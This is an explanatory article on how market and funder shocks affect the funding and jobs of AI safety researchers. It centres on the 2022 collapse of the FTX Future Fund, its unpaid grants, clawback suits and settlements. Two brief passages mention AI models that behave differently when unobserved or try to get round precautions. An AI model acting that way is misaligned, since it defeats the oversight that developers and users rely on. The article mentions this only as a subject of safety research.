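# Financial shocks and the funding and staffing of AI safety work

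## Who pays for AI safety work, and how can a financial shock reach it?

AI safety work is research, evaluation, policy and training meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The people who do it work in charities, universities, companies and a few government bodies. Few of them sell anything that would cover their salaries, so their pay comes from philanthropic grants, the budgets of AI and technology companies, or public money. A market shock, meaning a fall in asset prices or revenue, leaves donors and employers with less to spend. A funder shock happens when one funder fails, withdraws or changes its policy, which can occur while markets are rising. The best-known funder shock is the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable foundation had quickly become a major donor to the field.

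The AI safety field is small. A rough count in September 2025 found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. The count has errors in both directions. It listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, where a member of the group would have counted about 18, and 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It also leaves out many academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. Even if the true number were twice as large, the loss of a single employer with fifty safety staff would be noticeable across the field.

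### The three sources of money

Philanthropy pays for most of the independent work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes grants for Cybench, a Stanford test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and for public data on AI progress from the research group Epoch AI. It also describes grants to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that designs precautions meant to work even if a model tries to get round them, and for courses and scholarships for people entering the field. University groups receive philanthropic money too. Ohio State's *Event Recap* mentions a $500,000 award for AI safety from Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, to three of the university's researchers. Individuals can get smaller grants of a few thousand dollars for a project, or a year's living costs while they change careers.

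Companies pay mainly for internal teams that study and test their own models. These teams can work with unreleased systems and with far more computing power than most nonprofits can afford, so outsiders cannot easily replace them. The teams are not large. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared the investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent making the systems more powerful.

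Governments pay for specialist institutes and for research grants. In the 2025 count, the UK's AI Security Institute had about 75 people, the European AI Office had 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had 10. Two US research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run a grant programme called AI Forge with the US centre. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it offers universities about $1.5 million over one year for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

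### The main philanthropic funders

The largest philanthropic funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to bring in many more donors. Across all its causes, it directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025.

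Several other funders also depend on one fortune or one asset. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and since 2026 some of Moskovitz's. Schmidt Sciences, which belongs to Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, pays mostly for academic research. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on the company's value. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which opened in September 2026, draws on a pledge by the German technology investor Jan Beckers.

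Other funders pool or direct money from many donors. Longview Philanthropy advises rich individuals and runs its own funds. The Astralis Foundation collects money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia, and accepts none from the major AI companies or their employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager set up in 2023, makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems.

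Individuals and new projects are most likely to deal with smaller grantmakers. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began giving grants on a large scale in 2026. Manifund runs a public platform where funders give people called regrantors a budget to spend on projects of their choice. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the older Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, and Lightcone Commons, which started the same summer, has a panel of evaluators advise several donors at once. Funding is more concentrated than it looks from this list, because Moskovitz's money reaches grantees through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and BlueDot has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving.

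### Alignment, trust and safety, and responsible AI

Newspapers often use "safety team" for groups of people who do different jobs. Alignment research is the part of AI safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A researcher might test whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is checking. Trust-and-safety teams write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse. *What We Do*, published by TSPA, the profession's association, describes their task as deciding which content and behaviour are appropriate on a service. In practice, they deal with problems such as fraud, harassment and child abuse material. Responsible-AI teams review a company's AI products for bias, misuse and other harms. For instance, they might check whether a hiring tool marks down women.

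Some evidence suggests that the research communities behind these jobs are separate too. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety and ethics by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. Ethics here means work on fairness, accountability and present harms, which is close to what responsible-AI teams do. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one category. The split is less sharp than that figure suggests, because about half of those authors had work that matched keywords from both fields. The data also cover published researchers and not content moderators, so they are only indirect evidence about company teams.

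These teams share an employer and a weak position in its budget. Coefficient Giving has argued that competition pushes a frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the company gains quickly from better capabilities while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly fall on other people. Much the same applies to moderation and product review, where success means that something bad did not happen. An executive looking for savings may well cut all of these teams in the same week and for the same reason. The losses should be counted separately, though, because dismissing a hundred moderators does not reduce alignment research, and a company can close its responsible-AI team without cutting the people who study alignment.

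### From a donor's losses to a lost job

When a donor's wealth is in shares, a fall in their price doesn't affect grantees at first, because the donor gives away only a small part of the fortune each year. Someone with $10 billion who gives $500 million a year can lose half the fortune and still give $500 million the next year, which would be 10% of the remaining fortune instead of 5%. The fall first affects plans for later years and the standard that new proposals have to meet.

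Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value in 2022, its chief executive, Berger, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Its grants nevertheless rose that year, from about $400 million to more than $650 million. The organisation did scale back its plans. It lowered a tentative $500 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global-health programmes, to $350 million, and dropped its definite spending goals for 2024 and 2025. Its spending on long-term risks, including AI, went up. In a later review, Coefficient Giving wrote that its assets had halved and then recovered half their losses, which would put them at about three-quarters of where they started. This is only one funder in one slump, and a more nervous donor could have cut sooner. Still, it shows that a large fall in a funder's wealth need not reduce safety grants in the same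 year, and that a good deal depends on which cause the funder chooses to cut.

A second delay comes from the gap between commitment, which is money promised to a grantee, and disbursement, which is money paid. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press figures that Manifund collected. Long grants can widen the gap. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. If a funder stops making new commitments but honours the old ones, its grantees have until the last instalment to find other money. Open Philanthropy did this in November 2022, when it paused most new commitments on long-term risks for what it expected to be about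 a month. If the funder fails, the promised instalments may never arrive. The staff of FTX's grant programme resigned that same month, saying that they could no longer process grants.

After the last payment the grantee lives on its reserves. Runway is the number of months it can operate on them if no new money arrives. Suppose a nonprofit spends $200,000 a month, has income that just covers this, and holds $1.2 million in reserve. With no income at all it has six months:

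$1,200,000 ÷ $200,000 = 6

Now a funder that supplies 60% of its income withdraws. The other 40% still brings in $80,000 a month, so the reserve has to cover only the missing $120,000:

$1,200,000 ÷ $120,000 = 10

The organisation's money will last ten months. If the lost funder had supplied 40%, the monthly gap would have been $80,000 and the money would have lasted fifteen months; at 90%, it would have lasted less than seven. Heavier dependence on one funder therefore means both a deeper cut and less time to react to it.

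Ten months is also longer than the managers can safely wait. If they act at once, they can make the money last seventeen months by spending about $151,000 a month, a cut of a quarter. If they first carry on as before for five months in the hope of a new donor, they will have $600,000 left and must cut spending by 35%, to $130,000 a month, to reach the same date. Salaries are usually most of a research group's budget, so the deeper cut means losing more staff. A cautious director will probably freeze hiring in the first weeks and then let short contracts lapse, so jobs start to go long before the money runs out.

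The example's weakest assumption is that the other 40% continues. Other donors may own the same kind of shares, or may be passing on money from the funder that has just left. Coefficient Giving also says that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, and that a dollar from someone else can therefore let them accept about another dollar from Good Ventures. Presumably this also works in reverse, so a grantee that limits its largest donor to about half of its funding, and loses a dollar from a small donor, has to turn down about a dollar from the large one or exceed its limit.

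Individuals on grants have much less protection, since they can rely only on what remains of the grant and their own savings. Academics are in between. A professor with a permanent post keeps it when a grant ends, but the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers the grant supported may have to leave or change subject.

### Companies and governments

A financial shock can reach a safety team inside a company more directly. The team normally has no grant agreement or reserve of its own, only a budget that executives can change whenever they revise the forecast. If sales disappoint, or the share price drops and investors press for lower costs, executives may set a lower headcount target. A lower share price can matter even when sales are good, because technology companies pay staff partly in shares and then need more shares or cash to keep the same person. An AI company that spends more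 than it earns is similarly dependent on its next round of investment. Notice and severance pay give laid-off staff some weeks or months of income, but their work can stop on the day of the announcement. Managers can also shrink a team without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies open or giving its computing power to another group, and layoff counts would not include these cuts.

Public funding tends to follow the budget calendar. The US Congress votes on most agency funding each year, and the UK Treasury usually sets departmental budgets for several years at a time, so a recession that reduces tax revenue may take a year or more to affect an institute's staff. The institute is then more likely to start by freezing hiring and letting fixed-term contracts lapse than by making mass dismissals. A policy change can affect an institute sooner, since a new minister can redirect it in the middle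 of a budget period. University laboratories that rely on one-year grants, like those from AI Forge, would run short of money within about twelve months if a funding round were cancelled.

The three routes also overlap. The backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A bad year for technology companies could therefore reduce funding for what looks like a government programme. Outsiders cannot work out by how much because, as Manifund notes, the backers' individual contributions are not public.

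## What did the collapse of FTX do to AI safety grants?

The FTX Future Fund, the branch of the FTX Foundation that paid for work on humanity's long-term future, opened on 28 February 2022. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. By September it had awarded about $160 million across all its causes, and roughly half of what it awarded probably never reached the grantees. Perhaps $20 million to $30 million of the $160 million was for AI safety, but many of those awards went to individuals and new projects, so the collapse affected more people than one would expect from the sum.

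### From launch to bankruptcy

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, often said that he had gone into finance to earn money for charity. He took the idea from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give their money and time where they will do the most good. In its launch post, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion. Its interests included the safe development of AI, biological risks, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. The other major donors were Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all senior figures at FTX or at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so the fund's main donors in effect shared a single source of wealth.

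The FTX Future Fund started with a team of four, too few to study hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of proposals in the usual way. The team treated the first year as a test of grantmaking methods that could grow quickly. A three-week open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69, about 4%. The fund also recruited regrantors, who could propose grants from budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It had 20 regrantors in February and more than 100 by early April, and set aside over $100 million for them to use by October. The staff checked their proposals mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The staff also chose some grants themselves, including most of the largest.

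In a report on its first months, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments by mid-June, worth about $132 million. The amounts below are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Who chose the grant | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Staff, through the open call | 69 grants, $26 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
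| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |
| Total | 262 grants, $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million |

AI accounted for 29% of the fund's grants but only 15% of its money. Regrantors chose almost four-fifths of the AI grants, compared with under two-thirds of the fund's grants overall. The average AI grant was about $260,000, roughly half the average for all causes, and a typical one was probably much smaller. The fund gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, partly because the work might help people supervise AI systems. The fund probably counted this as an AI grant. If so, this and one other award made up about half of the AI money, and the other 74 AI grants averaged around $135,000.

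Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, was awarded $1.5 million for himself, his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory. A summer course called ML Safety Scholars was awarded up to $490,000 to teach up to 100 students for nine weeks. Andi Peng's grant was $42,600 for salary and computing power for alignment research, and Thomas Kwa's was $37,500 for AI safety research. More than 20 university students were awarded $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer study and research, mostly in AI safety.

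The fund was pleased with its regrantors, who took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. By June it had no plans to hold another open call in the following months. Its awards had reached $160 million by 1 September (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*).

FTX's crisis became public in the second week of November 2022. In their resignation post, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues at the FTX Future Fund wrote that they would probably be unable to honour many of their commitments, and that they had basic doubts about whether the businesses behind the fund were legitimate. Some newspapers later dated the resignation to 11 November, the day of the bankruptcy filing, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, had already reported early that morning that the team resigned on Thursday the 10th.

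### How much of the money arrived

The fund's June total of $132 million does not separate grants paid from grants promised. Reuters's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) later treated the whole amount as spent, although its main example is a student whose approved grant had still not arrived by November. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* is a better guide to the gap. It cites a person familiar with the fund who estimated that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid. This estimate comes from a single anonymous source, who apparently had access to private information about the fund.

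Subtracting $90 million from $160 million leaves about $70 million paid. The true figure could be higher, because the fund may have made more awards in September and October, and its public list was out of date when it closed. The *Future Fund* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, puts the fund's grants at around $100 million. A reasonable range for the money paid is therefore $70 million to $100 million. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* gives about $160 million as the amount grantees never received, which can't be right if that was the total awarded, since some grantees had certainly been paid.

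The same wiki gives $32 million as the AI safety share of the first 262 grants, where the fund's own table has $20 million. The $32 million is close to what regrantors had given to all causes by June, so someone may have confused the two. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety. That figure could be correct for a later date, since the fund kept making grants after June, but earmarked money was not necessarily paid. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* similarly warns that its own estimate, which covers grants up to August 2022, may be too high if the fund did not fulfil many of them.

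If AI grants went unpaid at the same rate as other grants, AI safety lost between $10 million and $17 million in promised money. The rate for AI may well have been lower, because AI had more than its share of small grants, and it is easier to pay a person $20,000 at once than an organisation $15 million. The estimate also excludes renewals that grantees hoped for but the fund had not yet promised.

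Some reports give a far larger number, more than $530 million. The New York Times got this total by adding up what FTX and its executives had given or promised to over 70 organisations connected with AI. About $500 million of it was an investment in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in return for shares that FTX's bankrupt estate later sold. Anthropic had already received the cash, so the collapse did not take that $500 million away from AI safety work. The remaining $30 million or so is the number to compare with the fund's own figures.

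The promises failed so suddenly partly because the fund seems to have had little or no money of its own. It never disclosed an endowment. When it gave $25,000 in May to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, the money came from North Dimension Inc., one of the more than 130 entities in FTX's bankruptcy. A foundation that held its donors' gifts in ordinary investments could have kept paying grants for a while after the donors' business failed, at least if the gifts were lawful.

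### What happened to the grantees

The grantees that reporters covered mostly worked outside AI safety, but their finances were much like those of AI safety groups. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, was due to receive $5 million in three parts for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. The money came from Building a Stronger Future, a separate Bankman-Fried family foundation. The first part arrived in February 2022. In November the foundation put the other two, due in April 2023 and April 2024, on hold. ProPublica's leaders told their staff that the work would continue with other resources. They also had five months before the next payment was due, which is a long time for an organisation with other donors.

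The Centre for Effective Altruism was probably in a similar position. The Future Fund had awarded it $13.9 million, and Kahn found that its British charity held £23 million in assets in mid-2021. The charity had already listed the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its filings. Some of its assets may have been property or restricted funds rather than reserves, but an organisation of this size could at least plan its cuts over months.

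Some grantees who had been paid still felt unable to use the money. 1Day Sooner received another $350,000 from the fund in August. At the end of November it had spent none of this and had no immediate plans to, because it was unsure where the money came from and whether it could keep it. A student in the United States was trying to return a grant of more than $150,000. Lawyers for the estate might eventually ask for money already paid to be returned, and some grantees felt uneasy about spending what might have been stolen from FTX's customers. So the $90 million in unpaid grants understates how much work stopped or slowed in the first months.

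At least 20 university researchers, some in fields other than AI safety, had FTX grants of more than $100,000 each, worth more than $13 million in total. The grant to Levine's group at Cornell was among the larger ones for AI, and a missing instalment would probably have hurt his students and collaborators more than Levine. Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge did not respond when Reuters asked about the grants, and universities rarely announce that they have decided not to renew a research post, so the number of academic jobs lost is hard to establish.

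The clearest loss was Korbinian Kettnaker's. He began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, and the Future Fund had approved $158,000 towards his tuition of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. He expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, his college agreed to wait for its fees and gave him until 31 January, 81 days after the filing, to find another source. He couldn't find one, so he asked the university to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

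Kettnaker's work was not necessarily AI safety work, and one student can't represent a few hundred grantees. But like Kettnaker, many people in AI safety lived on a single grant. ProPublica, by contrast, lost far more money but expected to carry on.

A few organisations avoided the problem by turning the fund down. Our World in Data, which publishes research on global living standards, declined $7.5 million after its trustees carried out checks. MITRE, an American research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on bioweapons. Neither would say why. It would be unfair to expect the same of an individual researcher. Ridge Barker, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg, pointed out that large investors such as Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had studied FTX with far greater resources and still missed the fraud.

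### Emergency money

People who lost a grant needed a replacement quickly, at a time when Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, had paused most new commitments. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, was an obvious place to apply, but it got about half of its own money from Open Philanthropy. Someone with two alternatives in mind might therefore have found that both depended on the same donors.

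In the next few weeks, Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees working in its own areas of long-term risk to apply for support, and Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered modest emergency grants to those who needed cash at once. Neither automatically took over the Future Fund's commitments, so grantees had to apply again and persuade a new funder, which might have a higher standard or less interest in the project. This was mainly an inconvenience for an organisation with a year's reserves, but a month's pause would have used up more than a third of the time available to someone in Kettnaker's position.

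Replacing the smallest grants would have cost little. By June the fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000 across all causes, and a donor could in principle have covered all of them in full, including any already paid, for about $2 million. That was less than 2% of what the fund had awarded by then. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more came to $109 million.

The difficulty for other funders was the work of evaluating the grants. It can take nearly as long to check a $20,000 proposal as one for $500,000, and there were almost three times as many small grants as large ones. The Future Fund believed that without its regrantors it would not have known about most of their projects, and other funders were presumably no better informed. A new grantmaker would often have been assessing someone with a short track record whom only one regrantor knew well, and that regrantor no longer had a budget.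 Relying on regrantors' knowledge had saved the fund time, but that knowledge was hard to pass on to another institution in the middle of a crisis.

### Did the fund's design make the damage worse?

There is a good case that the speed of the fund's grants made its collapse harder on some recipients. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, in time for him to choose this over a pending offer from a law firm. The fund regarded this as a success, with some reason, and similar grants helped people move into AI safety. But a person who turns down a salaried job for a grant gives up a fairly secure income, and may not be able to get the offer back if the funder fails six months later.

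Projects that received small first grants also needed second ones. The fund paid regrantors partly based on whether it later funded the projects they had started, so it evidently expected some of those projects to seek more money from it. A new AI safety group with a few months' money had little chance to find a second donor before it needed one, and the fund, its most likely source of another grant, no longer existed.

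Short grants did limit the damage in another way. ML Safety Scholars was a summer course, so it should have been over by November, as should the student projects. If the fund paid these grants promptly, the participants got what they were promised and lost only the chance of a second grant. The people in the worst position were those whose work had just begun, like Kettnaker, or whose first grant was about to end. Every new project is in one of these positions at some point, so a fund that starts dozens of them in a few months will have many at risk whenever it fails.

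Defenders of the fund can reply that many of these projects would never have existed without it. If so, the comparison should be with a world with no FTX money, where Peng's or Kwa's grant might never have been made. The fund's June figures give this some support. Staff thought they would otherwise have missed most of the regrant opportunities. They considered the regrants about as good as the projects they had found in other ways, and thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants by value even without giving the regrantors special trust.

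This was the fund's own opinion of grants only a few months old, and the fund said it was too early to judge much of the evidence. The opinion also concerned what the fund itself would have found, not whether Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund would have paid for it. The fund had expected other donors to support most of the best of its large staff-chosen grants anyway. These grantees may have stopped looking for other donors once the Future Fund said yes, so they could have ended up worse off than if FTX had never existed.

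The reply is much more convincing about the field as a whole than about individuals. Research finished in the summer of 2022 was not lost when FTX collapsed in November, and some of the students it brought in may have stayed. Kettnaker might never have started at Cambridge without the fund's promise, but by February he had lost his funding, his place was on hold, and he had spent a term on a doctorate he could not continue.

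## Could grantees keep the FTX money they had already received?

Grantees could not be sure of keeping FTX money they had already received. A bankrupt company's estate (its remaining assets and the managers who run them for the creditors) can try to recover money the company paid out before it failed, a process called clawback. Charities have few defences against it, and ignorance of the fraud is not a sufficient one. One large charity repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, and another organisation repaid about half. Many people with small grants probably kept them, because suing them would have cost the estate more than it could recover.

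### How clawback works

Under section 547 of the US Bankruptcy Code, an estate can recover many of the payments the company made to existing creditors in the 90 days before filing. This prevents a failing company from paying its favourite creditors in full while the others get little. In FTX's case the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. The rule matters less to charities because a gift doesn't normally repay a debt, although an estate might argue that an instalment under a binding grant agreement does.

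Section 548 was a much greater danger to FTX's grantees. It lets the estate recover "fraudulent transfers" made in the two years before filing, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A payment counts as actual fraud if the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It counts as constructive fraud, whatever the company intended, if the company received less than reasonably equivalent value for it and was insolvent or became so. The Future Fund opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so all of its grants fell within the two years.

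The estate can sometimes go back further. *Enhancing the Estate* explains that section 544(b) lets a bankruptcy trustee take the place of a creditor who could have challenged the payment under state law. Many states allow challenges to payments up to about four years old.

A recipient that took a payment in good faith can keep it only up to the value it gave in return. If FTX paid an honest shop $100,000 for computers, the shop can keep the money because FTX received $100,000 of equipment that its creditors could sell. An alignment researcher with a $100,000 grant may have written excellent papers, but FTX's creditors couldn't sell them. Treeman, in a law-journal comment on church donations, describes churches that had to give up tithes they had received in good faith and spent long before.

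Congress created an exception for charitable gifts in 1998, partly because trustees seemed to be pursuing church donations more often, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The exception protects gifts from individuals, within limits, and only against claims of constructive fraud. FTX's grants came from companies and a foundation, and the estate could also allege actual fraud. Habryka, who runs one of the organisations the estate later sued, thought Congress should extend the exception to corporate and foundation donors. A commenter replied that this wouldn't help against claims of actual fraud, and that if recent corporate gifts were strongly protected, the owners of a failing business might give its money to charity instead of paying its creditors. This objection is serious because FTX made most of its large gifts in its last year.

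### What the grantees repaid

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, had received $1.25 million and spent little of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the center said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the legal position. Other supporters were happy to fill the gap. The center set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it, minus legal and administrative expenses. ProPublica also decided within weeks of the bankruptcy to return the $1.6 million it had received, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*. Stanford University, which had about $5.5 million in FTX gifts, told Fortune (2023) that it would return them in full.

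Effective Ventures made a much larger repayment. It was then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and several other projects, so only part of its FTX money was for AI safety. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, its US and UK charities paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $22.5 million came from the US charity and $4.2 million from the UK one. They repaid the full amount even though Mintz, a law firm hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

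In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the US charity had from 2018 and 2019, according to a commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes*, where Habryka had pointed to the court motion for the US settlement. Most of this money dated from 2018, more than four years before the bankruptcy, and would have been hard to recover. People who had received FTX money through the charity could also take some comfort from the motion, which stated that many of them had received too little to be worth suing.

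Effective Ventures paid the estate with money from FTX or from a donor who knew how it would be used, so its projects could assure new donors that their gifts would not go to the estate. It didn't name the donor, but Habryka guessed it was Open Philanthropy. If so, the field's largest funder bore part of a loss that started with FTX.

The estate also looked into the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to obtain details of the payments and any contracts. The estate did not claim repayment in this request, but a nonprofit in this position needs a lawyer, and its managers would be unwise to assume they can keep the money.

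### The dispute with Lightcone

Lightcone Infrastructure runs a conference venue in Berkeley and two websites where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. It had received about $4 million in FTX grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Habryka, its head, asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing bills. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of its assets and cash. The estate refused and made no counter-offer.

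Habryka had also left some of the estate's letters unanswered. He spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed all advised him to wait, because anything he said might help the estate's case. He later thought waiting had been a mistake. Following their advice was understandable for someone with no experience of bankruptcy, but the silence made Lightcone look evasive, and the estate mentioned it in its complaint.

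The estate filed the complaint on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The Center for Applied Rationality was Lightcone's legal sponsor. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* gives the sum in dispute as $4.9 million. Habryka said this included a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid towards the Berkeley venue, and that Lightcone never owned the deposit, which a title company still held.

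The two sides settled for $1.7 million, more than twice Lightcone's original offer. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that the settlement was around half of what Lightcone had received from FTX, and that legal fees took another 15%, or between $500,000 and $600,000. The case took most of Habryka's energy for a year.

Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid the settlement, mostly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what the fund's advisers recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million. The advisers would therefore have to recommend almost $2.6 million before Lightcone got its full grants again. In effect, Lightcone was using new AI safety money to pay for work it had finished in 2022.

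### How much should a grantee hold back?

Estates generally have two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring this kind of lawsuit, so FTX's grantees had to plan for a possible claim until November 2024. A grantee that set its money aside until then might eventually keep it, but could not spend it on research in the meantime. The Alignment Research Center could afford to wait because it had other supporters, but an organisation that depended on its grant would have found it harder to leave the money unspent.

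Suppose a nonprofit received $2 million from FTX in 2022 and has spent $1.5 million of it. It has the remaining $500,000, plus $1 million from other donors that it is free to use for any purpose. It spends $50,000 a month more than it takes in. If it had to settle on Lightcone's terms, it would pay half of the grant to the estate and another 15% to lawyers:

$1,000,000 + $300,000 = $1,300,000

| What it holds back | Amount | Left to spend | Runway |
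|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1,500,000 | 30 months |
| The unspent part of the grant | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 20 months |
| A settlement and legal fees | $1,300,000 | $200,000 | 4 months |
| The whole grant | $2,000,000 | None ($500,000 short) | 0 months |

If the managers think there is an even chance of a claim that would end this way, the expected cost is $650,000. The nonprofit will never owe exactly this amount, but it is a reasonable guide. Holding back about $600,000 (the unspent grant plus $100,000 for a lawyer) would leave eighteen months of runway, during which the managers could look for a donor willing to contribute to a settlement. Setting aside the full $1.3 million would be safer if the estate sued, but the nonprofit would have to start dismissing staff almost immediately over a claim that might never come.

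Lightcone's percentages may not apply to smaller grants. Legal fees don't shrink in proportion to the claim, so someone with a $50,000 grant could spend most of it on a defence. The estate's fees don't shrink in proportion either, which is why small grantees were fairly safe in practice even though the law gave them little protection.

### What happened to the Anthropic shares

FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic for a reported 13.56% of the company. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026), this stake fell to about 8% as Anthropic issued shares to new investors. The shares still gained a lot of value. In late 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and Google up to $2 billion, and the estate pointed to the shares' rise when it asked the court to approve a sale, as the American Bankruptcy Institute reported.

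The estate sold about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million in March 2024 and the rest for about $452 million a few months later. The largest buyer in March was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. The sales raised just over $1.3 billion in total, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. The shares would be worth far more in 2026, but the estate's managers had to raise cash for the creditors, and making them wait for a bet on AI would have been hard to justify.

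The money went to FTX's customers and other creditors. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to distribute up to $16.3 billion, according to CoinDesk (2024), and the Anthropic sales amounted to about 8% of that. The payments continued into 2026. Crypto Craft's *After Returning Billions Last Year, FTX Starts Another Creditor Payout Round* (2026) gives expected recoveries of 54% to 120%, though the low end probably reflects what some creditors had received by then rather than their final recovery.

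### Should grantees return money they could legally keep?

The main argument for returning the money is that much of it came from customers' deposits, and a grantee's good faith doesn't change who the victims were. One of the commenters who debated the law with Habryka added that a charity at least made some progress towards its aims with the money it spent, while the customers got nothing. The blogger Aceso Under Glass had $6,000 of an FTX grant left and concluded in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that keeping it would be wrong, and that the best choices were to return it to the victims through the estate or donate it elsewhere.

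The argument for returning the money is weaker when the grantee has already spent it. Repayment then has to come from savings or another donor, and a donor who wanted to support alignment research may not want to compensate cryptocurrency investors instead. The likely payouts also made the victims' need less urgent, and the Alignment Research Center had said in 2022 that it might reconsider if customers and creditors were made whole. Part of any repayment would also go to professional investors who had not lost deposits themselves, because investment funds had bought many customers' claims at a discount. But the plan valued customers' holdings at November 2022 prices, and bitcoin was worth several times as much by the end of 2024, so even a customer who received 120% could be much worse off than if FTX had returned the coins.

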